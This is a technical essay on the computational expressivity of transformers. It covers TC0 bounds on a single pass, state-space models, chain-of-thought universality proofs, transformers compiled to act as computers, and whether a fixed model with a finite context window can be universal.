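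For tasks that are easy for ordinary computers, the limits depend on TC0 being smaller than the classes above it, as complexity theorists generally believe. *Let Me Think!* (2025) calls it a common conjecture that TC0 circuits cannot determine whether two points in a graph are connected. If that is true, a single pass through a transformer cannot do so for large enough graphs. Similarly, if TC0 differs from P, one pass cannot check every set of if-then rules for contradictions. Nobody has proved either separation, and Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026.

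Later results are a reason to keep the "if" in these statements. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long it takes to find an assignment that makes a logical formula true. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, from 97 to 95 percent. His confidence rose to 96 percent in November, when both companies proved that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits built from addition and multiplication. That proof doesn't settle whether TC0 is smaller than P. Lance Fortnow's blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that these algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, and that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional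 complexity classes.

Refuting one hardness belief is only weak evidence against another, and it would be much more surprising if TC0 and P turned out to be equal. Merrill and Sabharwal propose testing such beliefs by training a transformer on a problem believed to be outside TC0. If it generalised perfectly to harder examples than it had seen, that would be a hint that the belief was wrong.

### Keeping track of a shuffle

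The standard example of a task just above TC0 is composing a long list of permutations of five objects. Suppose five books stand on a shelf in the order ABCDE, and someone reads out instructions for rearranging them. "Swap the first two" gives BACDE, and "move the last one to the front" then gives EBACD. Following the second instruction first gives AEBCD instead. The task is to report the final order of the books after any number of instructions.

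Tracking the order of five books through a list of rearrangements is easy for anyone who can follow the list step by step. Five books have only 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can do it, and therefore so can one of Kleene's nets of on-off neurons. A transformer making one pass can't work through a long list one instruction at a time. But it can combine neighbouring instructions, because one rearrangement followed by another amounts to a single rearrangement. Combining a thousand instructions in pairs leaves 500, then 250, and after ten rounds just one. A million instructions take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows very slowly as the list gets longer, but a fixed number of layers will eventually be too few unless there is a better shortcut.

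A TC0 method exists for two books. Each instruction either swaps them or leaves them alone, so the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and circuits with majority gates can count at a fixed depth. With three or four books, the order of the instructions matters, but the calculation still breaks down into a few stages of counting. With five books, it can no longer be broken down this way. David Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in NC1 can be translated into a list of permutations of five objects, so a TC0 method for five books would put all of NC1 inside TC0.

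According to the theory, the number of rounds has to increase with the length of the list if TC0 and NC1 are different. But ten rounds are enough for a thousand instructions, so researchers exaggerate slightly when they call the task inherently sequential, as they often do.

The example also shows why the hierarchy of languages that suits recurrent networks is a poor guide to transformers. Finite automata are at the bottom of that hierarchy, yet a finite automaton can track the books through a list of any length. Checking the multiplication of arbitrarily long numbers is in TC0, but no finite automaton can do it.

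### State-space models

State-space models look as though they should escape this limit, because they keep a state and update it at every token, as a recurrent network does. The difference is that they apply no nonlinear function to the state between steps. In the simplest case the update is

h′ = Ah + Bx,

where h is the state, x is the next piece of input, and A and B are tables of weights. If the state starts at zero, then after three tokens it is A²Bx₁ + ABx₂ + Bx₃. A computer can calculate the three terms separately and add them up, so it does not need to go through the tokens in order. This makes the models fast to train.

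It also keeps them within TC0, as *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves for the S4 and Mamba designs. S4 uses the same A at every step. In Mamba, A depends on the token but can only rescale each number in the state separately, and such rescalings have the same combined effect in any order. Tracking the books requires moving values from one place to another, and the order of those moves matters. The paper concludes that these models are no more able to track a state than transformers are.

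In the paper's experiments, a recurrent network with one layer easily learned the permutation task, whereas the state-space models needed more layers as the lists got longer. A modified state-space model, in which the token can change how the numbers in the state mix, could represent and learn the task. This is possible because A can be the rearrangement that the current token describes, so that the state tracks the books. But computing the final state then requires multiplying a long list of such tables together, which is the permutation task again. A computer can do this in a logarithmic number of rounds, though apparently not in a fixed number. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's speculation, since the modified model has to give up a little parallelism.

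### Finding a grandparent

Another kind of proof needs no assumption about TC0. It uses communication complexity, the number of bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each has only part of the input. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows this way that a single transformer layer cannot compose two functions if their domains are large enough. For example, composition is needed when a prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the mother of each of those mothers, and finally asks for the mother of Anna's mother.

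Imagine one person has the first list, another has the second, and a third has to answer. They all know the question is about Anna. The two people with lists may each send a message to the third but may not talk to each other. The person with the first list only has to send the name of Anna's mother. The person with the second list doesn't know who Anna's mother is, so the message has to cover the entire list, which takes about n·log₂ n bits.

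The last position in a one-layer transformer is like the person who has to answer, because it receives information only from positions that have not yet exchanged any. An attention layer usually has several parts, called heads, that each look things up separately. If H heads each pass on d numbers of p bits, the last position receives roughly Hdp bits. With 16 heads that each pass on 64 numbers of 16 bits, that is 16,384 bits, about enough for a list of 1,550 people. On longer lists the layer must sometimes be wrong, though it may still answer many questions correctly. A second layer solves this, because the first layer can find Anna's mother and the second can find that woman's mother.

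*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to models with any fixed number of layers L. It treats each layer as a round of messages and proves that L rounds of limited size are too few for a suitably long chain of function compositions. More layers allow more lookups, so deeper transformers can do tasks that shallower ones of moderate width cannot, a result called a depth hierarchy. The proof requires that each position use information only from earlier positions, as in a language model. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a similar result for transformers that use information from both directions would also give a new lower bound for constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough.

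Neither kind of proof shows that a large model will fail on a task of ordinary size. The TC0 bound applies to every fixed depth, but it excludes everyday computing tasks only if an unproved separation holds. The communication bound is unconditional, but for any particular task, adding a few layers or making them wider is enough to overcome it.

### How far a fixed depth reaches

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their result is asymptotic, meaning it applies once n is large enough. They don't specify how large, and the proof doesn't give a way to work it out. If a model stores 4,096 16-bit numbers at each position, or 65,536 bits, then with a million tokens c would have to be more than 3,000. The lookup tables in the proof would have more than n^3,000 rows. Ordinary arithmetic needs far smaller circuits, so we shouldn't take these tables as a description of how transformers work, but they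 show that "polynomial size" can be a very loose limit.

For some tasks there are concrete figures. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows how a transformer whose depth grows logarithmically can decide whether there is a path between two points in a network. In each round it doubles the length of the paths it knows about, because two points are joined by a path of at most 2k steps if some third point is within k steps of both. A round takes two layers, and there is some fixed overhead. A transformer with d layers can therefore handle any network of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points:

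| Layers | Points in the network |
|---|---|
| 40 | 1,024 |
| 60 | About a million |
| 80 | About a billion |

A table that records which pairs of 1,024 points are directly linked has more than a million entries. A prompt that describes the network of points this way will therefore usually fill the context window before the model runs out of layers. The paper gives a similar construction for regular languages, which include the task with the five books.

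Logarithmic depth may be close to the minimum a transformer needs to solve graph connectivity. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) connects transformers with a standard model of parallel computing, in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds. Researchers conjecture that connectivity takes at least a logarithmic number of rounds in that model. However, the constructions show only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites experiments in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs got larger.

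The TC0 bound also concerns exact answers to every possible input, and typical inputs can be much easier. In a network with many random links, most points are only a few steps apart, so a few rounds of doubling will nearly always give the right answer. In the permutation task, however, typical inputs are no easier. We can disguise any list of instructions by inserting a random rearrangement after each instruction and undoing it as part of the next. This gives a random list whose answer is easy to translate back into the answer for the original list. So a method that worked on most random lists would work on every list if we repeated it with different disguises, translated each answer back, and took the most common one.

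A looped transformer gains depth by sending its internal numbers back through the same layers several times before it produces any output. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the bound rises with the number of passes. If one pass corresponds to a circuit of depth d, then r passes correspond to a circuit of depth r·d. A fixed number of loops therefore leaves the model in TC0, while a number that grows with log n gives it the kind of depth that connectivity and the permutation task need. The drawback is that the loops have to run one after another.

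Merrill and Sabharwal conclude from their bound that transformers are not Turing-complete in practice. This is true of a single pass, and would be even if TC0 equaled P, because a computation that always stops after a fixed number of layers cannot run an arbitrary program. But they note that their formal setup does not cover models that read their own previous output. Language models do this whenever they generate more than one token.

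## The reply from universality: transformers that write down intermediate steps

A transformer can track the order of five books through a list of instructions of any length if it writes down the new order after each instruction. Each forward pass then only has to apply one instruction to the last order in the text. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible rearrangements, so a table with 14,400 rows covers every case. A longer list gets more passes, so the fixed number of layers no longer limits the list's length. Researchers use the terms "intermediate steps" and "chain of thought" for text that a model generates before its answer and can read back.

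The proofs that transformers are universal use the same idea, with a Turing machine's tape in place of the books. They don't conflict with the TC0 bound, which applies to each pass separately. *Transformers and Turing Machines*, a set of lecture slides by Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), explains that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by generating its steps, but "not if the answer is required immediately."

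### A tape that only grows

A Turing machine overwrites the squares of its tape, but a language model can't change text it has already generated. It can instead write down each change to the tape. Each token records one step of the machine: the symbol written, the direction of the move and the next state. A machine with six states, four symbols and two directions needs at most 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 different tokens.

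One example is a machine that counts upwards by repeatedly adding one to a binary number. We number the squares, or cells, from right to left and put a marker in cell 0 so the machine can find the right-hand end. Cell 1 starts with a 1 and the cells beyond it are blank, so the first number is one.

| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Where it came from | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
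| 1 | 1 | 1 | input | 0 | left |
| 2 | 2 | blank | input | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | step 1 | 0 | right |
| 4 | 0 | marker | input | marker | left |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | step 3 | 1 | right |
| 6 | 0 | marker | step 4 | marker | left |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | step 5 | 0 | left |

The number on the tape is 10 (two) after step 2 and 11 (three) after step 5, and step 7 begins the next carry. The transformer's text contains only the input and the list of changes, not the tape itself, so each forward pass has to work out the rest.

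The state is easy to find because the last token records it. The position of the machine's head is the starting cell plus the sum of its moves so far. If a left move counts as +1 and a right move as −1, the six moves before step 7 add up to zero, so the head is back at cell 1. Attention can compute the average move by giving every token the same weight, and the sum is that average times the number of tokens.

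The symbol under the head is whatever the machine last wrote in that cell, or the original input if it has never written there. The machine wrote to cell 1 in steps 1, 3 and 5, so the cell holds the symbol from step 5. The transformer therefore needs to find the most recent record for a given cell.

### The lookup, worked by hand

In attention, each position has a list of numbers called its key and another called its value, and the position doing the looking up has a list called its query. A position's score is the dot product of the query and its key, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Suppose for now that attention takes the value from the position with the highest score. We want the position that stores address i to score highest whenever the query is for i.

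The obvious choice is to use the address j itself as the key and i as the query, but the score is then i·j, which is always highest for the largest address. A second coordinate fixes this. If the key is (2j, −j²) and the query is (i, 1), the score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

This equals i² when j = i and is lower by at least 1 for every other whole number. The results for a query about address 3 are:

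| Address j | Key (2j, −j²) | Score | Score if the second entry were +j² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 5 | 55 |

The last column is there because *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), a widely cited blog post, gives the key as (2j, j²). With that sign, every query would return the largest address. It must be a misprint, because the post describes the quadratic term as a penalty on wrong addresses, and Chiang and colleagues give the key with a minus sign.

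To choose between several records for the same cell, Chiang and colleagues add a third coordinate that gives later records a slightly higher score. At step i, a record from step j gets a bonus of j/(2(i + 1)). The bonus is always less than a half, so a record with the wrong address can't outscore one with the right address. At step 7 of the counting machine, the query is about cell 1 and the bonus is j/16. The records from steps 1, 3 and 5 score 1 1/16, 1 3/16 and 1 5/16, and the others score at most 6/16. The record from step 5 scores highest, and its value is the 1 that the machine needs to read.

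The same trick works for division. If the query is (a, b) with b positive, the score is 2aj − bj², which is highest at j = a/b when a/b is a whole number. Chiang and colleagues use this to turn the average move back into the head's position.

### The proof by Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic announced the result in 2019 and gave the standard proof in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021). In their transformer, a single-layer encoder reads the input and a three-layer decoder generates the steps one at a time. For a Turing machine with Q states and G symbols, each position holds 2Q + 4G + 11 numbers, or 39 for six states and four symbols.

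Each decoder layer has one main job. The first applies the machine's rule table to the current state and symbol, which gives the next state, the symbol to write and the move. The second averages all the moves so far to find which cell the head will be on next. The third finds the last time the head was on that cell and fetches the symbol it wrote there. The decoder then outputs the new state and symbol, and the cycle repeats. While the machine is still reading its input, the symbol comes from the encoder instead.

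The transformer accepts an input if the Turing machine it simulates does, and never produces an answer if that machine runs for ever. Applying the construction to a universal Turing machine gives a single transformer that can run any program in its input. Qiu and colleagues later proved a similar result for programs supplied as prompts.

The proof depends on position codes, which are extra numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. Position n gets the numbers n, 1/n and 1/n². Pérez and colleagues show that without such codes, their transformers would respond only to the proportions of the different symbols. Such a transformer would give the same answer for aabb as for aaabbb, so it couldn't tell whether the number of a's was even. They also require that a Turing machine can calculate the codes and run the stopping test in polynomial time. Otherwise, someone could build the answer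 into the codes or the test.

Two other assumptions are further from practice, and one is exact arithmetic on fractions of any length. This requirement is much milder here than for Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks, even though Pérez and colleagues present their result as in the same spirit. Their decoder can output only finitely many different vectors, so the tape is stored in the text rather than in the digits of a number. Only the numbers that count positions grow. A run of a million steps needs 20 bits for a position and 40 for its square, whereas storing a stack of a million symbols in one neuron would take two million bits.

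Even so, common number formats run out of precision quickly if we use the lookup exactly as above. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) point out in *LM²* that bfloat16, a 16-bit format used for language models, represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. The square of 17 is 289, which bfloat16 rounds to 288. The key for address 17 then scores 256 on a query about address 16, the same as the correct key, so the lookup returns a mixture of the two. A network can avoid this by writing each address in binary, with one coordinate per bit, but longer addresses then need more coordinates. Either the precision or the width has to grow with the computation, so whether these proofs describe any single deployed model is a separate question.

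The other unrealistic assumption is hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score and splits it equally if there is a tie. Real transformers use softmax, which gives each position a weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If the right record leads by 1, it gets only about 2.7 times as much weight as the runner-up, so wrong records still affect the result. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant shifts more weight to the highest score. But the recency bonus separates neighbouring records by only 1/(2(i + 1)), which is about one two-millionth at step one million, so no fixed constant is large enough for every length.

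This left open whether transformers with ordinary softmax attention are universal. Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, credits Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin with proving in 2026 that these transformers are universal. In another 2026 proof, Brösamle and Eckstein simulate a Turing machine with softmax attention, using one generated token per machine step. Universality therefore does not depend on hard attention, which the early proofs used for convenience.

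### How many steps are enough

Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved the limits on a single pass, also worked out what transformers gain from different numbers of intermediate steps. They give their results in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), again for precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length n. In the table, the last row is the universality result:

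| Number of steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

If a transformer writes a logarithmic number of steps, an ordinary computer can store the generated text in memory proportional to log n. The computer can then simulate the forward passes one at a time within the same memory bound, so the whole calculation is in the class L.

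If the model always picks the most probable token, a simple argument lowers this bound to TC0. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the model writes 20 of them, so there are about a million possible texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the only one in which every token is the one the model would generate after the tokens before it. When the model writes log n tokens, the number of possible texts is polynomial in n, and checking them adds only a fixed amount to the circuit's depth. A larger vocabulary raises the degree of the polynomial but does not change the conclusion.

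So a logarithmic number of written steps does not extend what a transformer can compute, but a logarithmic number of loops through the same layers is enough for it to track the books or find out whether two points in a network are connected. Loops help more because they carry more information forward. Each loop passes on the full list of numbers at every position, whereas a written token passes on only a few bits. Writing things down does give a model extra depth, but with much less information carried from one step to the next.

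With a linear number of steps, the model can write one token for every input symbol. It can then recognise any regular language by writing down the state of a finite automaton after each symbol, as it does with the five books. It can't recognise anything beyond the context-sensitive languages, because its text is no longer than a fixed multiple of the input, and a machine with that much memory can store all of it. The context-sensitive languages are the ones that such a machine can recognise if it is also allowed to guess. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that a roughly linear number of steps may be necessary for many sequential reasoning problems.

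A polynomial number of steps gives exactly P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also reports. The transformer can't do more, because an ordinary computer can carry out polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. It can do that much because it can simulate a polynomial-time Turing machine one step at a time. Nearly every algorithm that programmers would consider practical runs in polynomial time. If TC0 is smaller than P, intermediate steps therefore remove all of the limits from the last section that concern practical algorithms. But they don't make hard problems easy. To calculate the permanent of a large table by the known methods, a transformer would have to write an exponentially long text.

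The upper bounds hold for every setting of the weights, so no trained transformer can exceed them. But *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* says that the positive results do not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well.

### The cost of simulating a Turing machine

Turing machines are slow because the head has to move one square at a time. An ordinary computer can read any memory address in one step, so it can sort n items in roughly n log n steps. A Turing machine with one tape provably needs at least on the order of n²/log n steps. A transformer that sorts by simulating such a machine needs at least that many forward passes.

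Pérez and colleagues observe that their transformers are not Turing-complete with fixed precision. Only finitely many positions could then have distinct codes. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang nevertheless proved in 2025 that transformers with a constant number of bits are Turing-complete.

A model can manage without numbered addresses by using the text as a queue. It repeatedly reads the symbol a set distance back and adds a copy to the end, changing the symbol where the machine's head is. The most recent stretch of text then always contains the whole tape. However, a simple version of this needs a thousand tokens for one machine step on a tape of a thousand squares. The model must also look back over the full length of the tape, so the context window has to grow even if the numbers inside the model do not. Li and Wang's constructions also use several tokens for each machine step. In 2026 they published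 a more efficient simulation that uses sparse attention, in which each position looks at only some of the earlier ones.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, used a transformer to simulate a Word RAM instead of a Turing machine. A Word RAM is an idealised version of an ordinary computer that stores data in words of w bits. Attention can reach any earlier position in one step, much as a computer can reach any memory address. Whenever the program changes its memory, the transformer writes the address in binary followed by the new value. To read an address, the transformer uses attention to find the last entry for that address. The program's current line number is also in memory, so the transformer looks that up first, then fetches the numbers that the line refers to, calculates the result and starts writing it down.

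For a program that runs for t steps on w-bit words, this takes a number of tokens proportional to t·w if the program only adds, subtracts, compares and handles individual bits, and to t·w² if it also multiplies or divides. The first figure cannot be reduced by more than a constant factor, because writing out a w-bit word with a fixed set of tokens takes about w tokens. Ignoring constant factors, a program that runs for a million steps on 20-bit words would need about 20 million tokens, or 400 million if it also multiplies or divides. Going through a Turing machine could take a trillion tokens.

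The drawback is that this transformer gets wider as the words get longer. It stores each word as separate bits, and the number of values at each position grows in proportion to w². A longer computation therefore needs extra weights that training on shorter computations would never have adjusted.

Li and colleagues also tried to keep the width fixed, which means packing each number into a few high-precision coordinates. In the encoding they use, which Merrill and Sabharwal introduced, the scores for addresses 999 and 1,000 differ by only about a trillionth. Converting between this form and binary text is the bigger problem. To write a 20-bit number, the model has to halve it about 20 times, and each halving starts from the result of the last. A fixed number of layers can't do this for numbers of every length, and an ordinary token carries only one bit of the result forward.

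They solve this either by letting the model pass on a list of numbers with each token or by adding a recurrent layer. Some recent language models already combine attention with recurrent layers. Nobody knows whether a standard transformer of fixed width can simulate ordinary computer memory this efficiently.

### Transformers built as computers

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) went beyond existence proofs and calculated the weights of a looped transformer that works as a universal computer. Its input, which they compare to a punch card, contains both the program and its data. Unlike a chain of thought, a loop lets the network overwrite its memory. Their basic machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is not positive. That instruction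 alone is enough for universal computation, although programs written with it are long.

Turkcan's Loom is a much more convenient machine of the same kind. It has 22 instructions and a compiler for a subset of the C language. The design is compact mostly because it reduces every instruction to a subtraction. To add two numbers, the network negates one and subtracts it, and to copy a number, it subtracts zero. Each pass through the eight layers fetches an instruction, reads the numbers it needs, subtracts, writes the result and determines the next instruction. The last layer rounds any stored value that has drifted slightly back to exactly 1 or −1, so small errors don't build up over thousands of passes.

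The default version of Loom has 4.7 million weights, of which 99.9 percent are zero and the rest take only 27 different values. It has room for 928 instructions and 64 eight-bit data items. Turkcan used it to run a sorting program, the game Snake and a simple 3D game, and used a narrower version with more data memory to solve Sudoku puzzles. All 111 of Loom's tests passed. But each instruction takes about 10 milliseconds on a good graphics card, so one move in Snake takes almost a second.

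The best-known system of this kind is a WebAssembly interpreter from Percepta, a company that builds AI systems for large institutions. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) list it under 11 March 2026, with Christos Tzamos as lead author. WebAssembly is a low-level instruction set into which programmers can compile C and other languages. The transformer has seven layers, and each position holds 36 numbers. It writes out every step of the program as text, using at most five tokens per instruction, and produces more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. In one demonstration, it ran a Sudoku solver on a famously hard puzzle and finished in under three minutes.

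| | Giannou and colleagues | Percepta | Loom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Instructions | SUBLEQ only | WebAssembly | 22 |
| Memory | Overwritten in place | Text that only grows | Overwritten in place |
| Cost of one instruction | One pass | Up to five tokens | One pass |

Percepta's main innovation is a faster lookup. Normally a transformer compares each new token's query with the key of every earlier token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Generating a million tokens takes about half a trillion comparisons for each attention head. Tzamos restricted every head to keys with two coordinates, which can be treated as points on a plane. The keys (2j, −j²) lie on a parabola that opens downwards, and the point farthest in the direction of the query has the highest dot product. For any set of points, that point is on the outer boundary, called the convex hull.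 If the program keeps the boundary points in order, it can find the right one by repeated halving, in about 20 comparisons for a million points.

This makes very long chains of thought practical, at least when each step needs only a few exact lookups. But a transformer is still a slow processor. The interpreter carries out roughly 6,000 to 30,000 instructions a second, while the chip it runs on can carry out billions.

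Percepta's transformer did not learn to do any of this from data. The blog post is a little confusing, because it says that the model "learns an interpreter" and then refers to the compilation machinery that generates the weights. The description of Percepta's published code is clearer: "Compile programs directly into transformer weights." Turkcan likewise states that none of Loom's weights are learned. The title *Can LLMs Be Computers?* is also misleading, since Percepta's interpreter is not a language model in the usual sense. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) classes it as a dedicated machine for running programs. The interpreter shows that a very small transformer has room for a complete computer, which the theoretical proofs had left unclear, but it provides no evidence that GPT or Claude contains one.

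Several people have since put compiled machinery inside actual language models. Chawla and Dhiman describe two systems by Divyansh Agrawal, Qwenputer and QwenPU, which add layers containing a processor to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba. QwenPU can run a tiny language model as a program on this processor. The large model generates about 25,000 tokens for every character the tiny one writes.

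Chawla and Dhiman avoided most of this overhead by giving up generality. They trained a small story-writing model under restrictions that kept all its arithmetic exact in bfloat16, then compiled that one network directly into extra layers of a Qwen model. The compiled network needs only one token per character, but it predicts text less well than the tiny model that QwenPU runs. Training produced the ability to write stories, so only the translation into Qwen's layers was constructed.

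Sah's own system adds circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to two existing language models, without any training, so that they can do exact arithmetic in the middle of a sentence. It has no processor and no loop. The circuits have constant depth and stay within TC0, and Sah notes that loops of unlimited length would require writing out the steps. On 1,200 six-digit problems, the two models with circuits scored 99.17 and 100 percent. When Sah instead fine-tuned the same models on 12,800 examples, they scored 42.2 and 61.7 percent. This is a direct example of weights that exist but that a particular training run did not find. The comparison is not entirely even, because the circuits added width that the fine-tuned models did not have.

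## Whether a fixed model with a finite context window can be universal

Percepta's interpreter and Loom are universal because people designed their weights for that purpose. A more ambitious claim is that one fixed model, possibly an ordinary language model, can run any program given the right prompt.

### A prompt for every program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a transformer by hand and proved, in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, that one finite set of weights is enough for it to compute every computable function. Each function has its own finite prompt. Given that prompt followed by an input of any length, the transformer computes the function's value by generating intermediate steps.

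The prompt is a program in a small language for a machine with two tapes, A and B, whose squares hold 0 or 1. An instruction can move either head one square, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another line depending on the symbol under the head, or halt. In this language, six instructions are enough to add one to a binary number on tape A, if the head starts on the rightmost digit:

| Line | Instruction |
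|---|---|
| 0 | If the square holds 0, go to line 4 |
| 1 | Write 0 |
| 2 | Move left |
| 3 | If the square holds 1, go to line 1 |
| 4 | Write 1 |
| 5 | Halt |

For 1011, lines 1 and 2 run twice and change the two 1s on the right to 0s. Line 4 then changes the next 0 to a 1, which gives 1100. Blank squares count as 0 in this example, but Qiu and colleagues write each digit as two symbols so that a program can distinguish a 0 from a blank.

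The transformer runs the program by writing down its steps, as in the proof by Pérez and colleagues. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine needs at most t log t tokens, ignoring constant factors.

Qiu and colleagues rule out three trivial explanations for the theorem. The transformer is finite, so it can't have memorised infinitely many functions. The prompt is also finite, so it can't list the answers for infinitely many inputs. And the procedures that turn the input into tokens and the tokens into an answer run in linear time, so they can't compute functions that need more time than that.

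But the proof uses hard attention and exact arithmetic, and its numbers need more bits as the text gets longer. It also doesn't establish anything about the models that companies have trained.

### Lag systems

An actual language model has a fixed window, so a long tape has to be stored outside it. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, keep the tape in a string that can be much longer than the window. The model reads the first few tokens of the string and generates a token, which a simple program adds to the far end. The window then moves forward by one token. The window never covers more than a small part of the string, but every token eventually reaches the front. Schuurmans and colleagues admit that this "might seem peculiar", because models are trained to predict the token just after the window, and here the output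 goes to the end of the string.

This procedure matches a Lag system, a model of computation that the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. It uses a list of rules, each of which specifies what to append when the string begins with a certain sequence of N symbols. At every step, the system applies the rule for the first N symbols, then deletes the first symbol.

In a toy example with N = 2, the symbols are letters, and a star marks the position of a head. Every rule appends a copy of the first letter and puts a star on the copy if the second letter has one.

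| Step | String | First two symbols | Symbol appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C* D | A B | A |
| 2 | B C* D A | B C* | B* |
| 3 | C* D A B* | C* D | C |
| Result | D A B* C | | |

If we think of the string as a ring, the letters are still in their original order, but the star has moved one place left, from C to B. With four letters, writing out every rule takes 48 lines.

Moving the star to the right takes many more steps, because these rules pass information only from a symbol to the one on its left. The star has to go the long way round the ring while other markers record where it started and how far it has gone. Schuurmans and colleagues compare two of these markers to the second and minute hands of a clock. With n symbols in the ring, simulating a leftward move of a Turing machine's head takes 2n steps and a rightward move takes about n³, so with a thousand symbols a leftward move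 takes 2,000 steps and a rightward move about a billion.

A system that deletes one symbol and appends one symbol at every step can never make its string longer. A Turing machine sometimes needs more tape, so a few rules append two symbols. When the head reaches the marker at the end of the tape, these rules add a blank square and put the marker back after it. The model generates a halt token after its one or two symbols, and the surrounding program discards that token.

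### The test on Llama 4 and on random networks

Schuurmans and colleagues built a universal Lag system by translating a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The system had 2,027 rules, and they found a prompt that got Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to follow all of them. Google has since retired the version they used for a later test, so nobody else can check it. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore repeated the work in 2026 with Llama 4, whose weights are public. They used a smaller Lag system with 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. All but 14 of its rules append a single symbol.

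They represented each symbol by two tokens and put the entire rule table in the system prompt. An automated search then revised the prompt, using the rules the model had got wrong, until the model got every rule right. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds so that the same two symbols always produced the same response.

Each call to the model contains only the system prompt and two symbols, so the 1,857 cases are the only ones that can come up in a valid run. Checking all of them therefore amounts to a proof, though a single wrong rule would have invalidated the result. Errors can't build up over a long computation, provided that the hardware and software give the same output every time, because every case that comes up is one the model has already handled correctly.

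For the untrained networks, Lewandowski and colleagues trained an encoder, which turns each symbol into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the output back into a symbol, instead of using a prompt. They left the random network between the two unchanged. They tried 30 random initialisations with three designs: an attention network, a recurrent network, and a network that updates some of its own weights as it reads. When the lists had 64 numbers, every run produced a code that got all the rules right, some after only about 1,000 training iterations.

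They conclude that a language model's ability to act as a universal computer doesn't come from training. Training improves "programmability", meaning how easily people can get the computation they want, since a trained model accepts instructions in English. They therefore blame failures on prompts, although they accept that the right prompt may be hard to find and that computational complexity limits what anyone can get in practice.

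### One model or a family of models

In a 2024 blog post, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*, Hessameddin Akhlaghpour called the published claims that transformers are Turing-complete "all misleading". He argued that some of the papers make conceptual errors, while others change essential properties of the model.

Cui and colleagues made the complaint more precise. They distinguish proofs about a fixed system, which has the same model, window and precision for inputs of every length, from proofs about a family of models, in which longer inputs get a larger window or more bits. All 14 papers they surveyed in the second group rely on a growing window, and 12 also rely on growing precision. Cui and colleagues think such proofs show what resources a task requires, but not that any single system is Turing-complete. They compare these proofs to an old theorem that every algorithm has a Boolean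 circuit for each input length, which doesn't make any one of those circuits universal.

The comparison to a family of circuits is unfair for some of the proofs. Such a family can have a different design for every input length, whereas Qiu and colleagues use the same weights for all lengths. A longer computation needs only a longer context window and more bits for the numbers that track positions, which is more like adding memory to a computer than replacing it.

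The complaint applies better to other proofs. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the number of layers in Brösamle and Eckstein's simulation with softmax attention grows with the logarithm of the running time. A longer computation therefore requires building a network with more weights.

### What the context manager contributes

Cui and colleagues also worked out what happens if the model, window and precision all stay fixed and only the context manager changes.

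When the window is full, the model can summarise its contents, replace them with the summary, and carry on reading. Coding assistants such as Claude Code have a command that does something like this. The text in the window is then all the system retains of what it has read. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the window holds N of them, there are only V^N possible texts, so the system is at most a finite automaton.

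A fixed model with a finite context window can't check whether the second half of an arbitrarily long text repeats the first half. When the text is long enough, there are more possible first halves than possible windows, so two different first halves must leave the same text in the window. If the second half then repeats one of them, the model will give the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers will be wrong. It also can't recognise palindromes of every length or check arbitrarily long additions.

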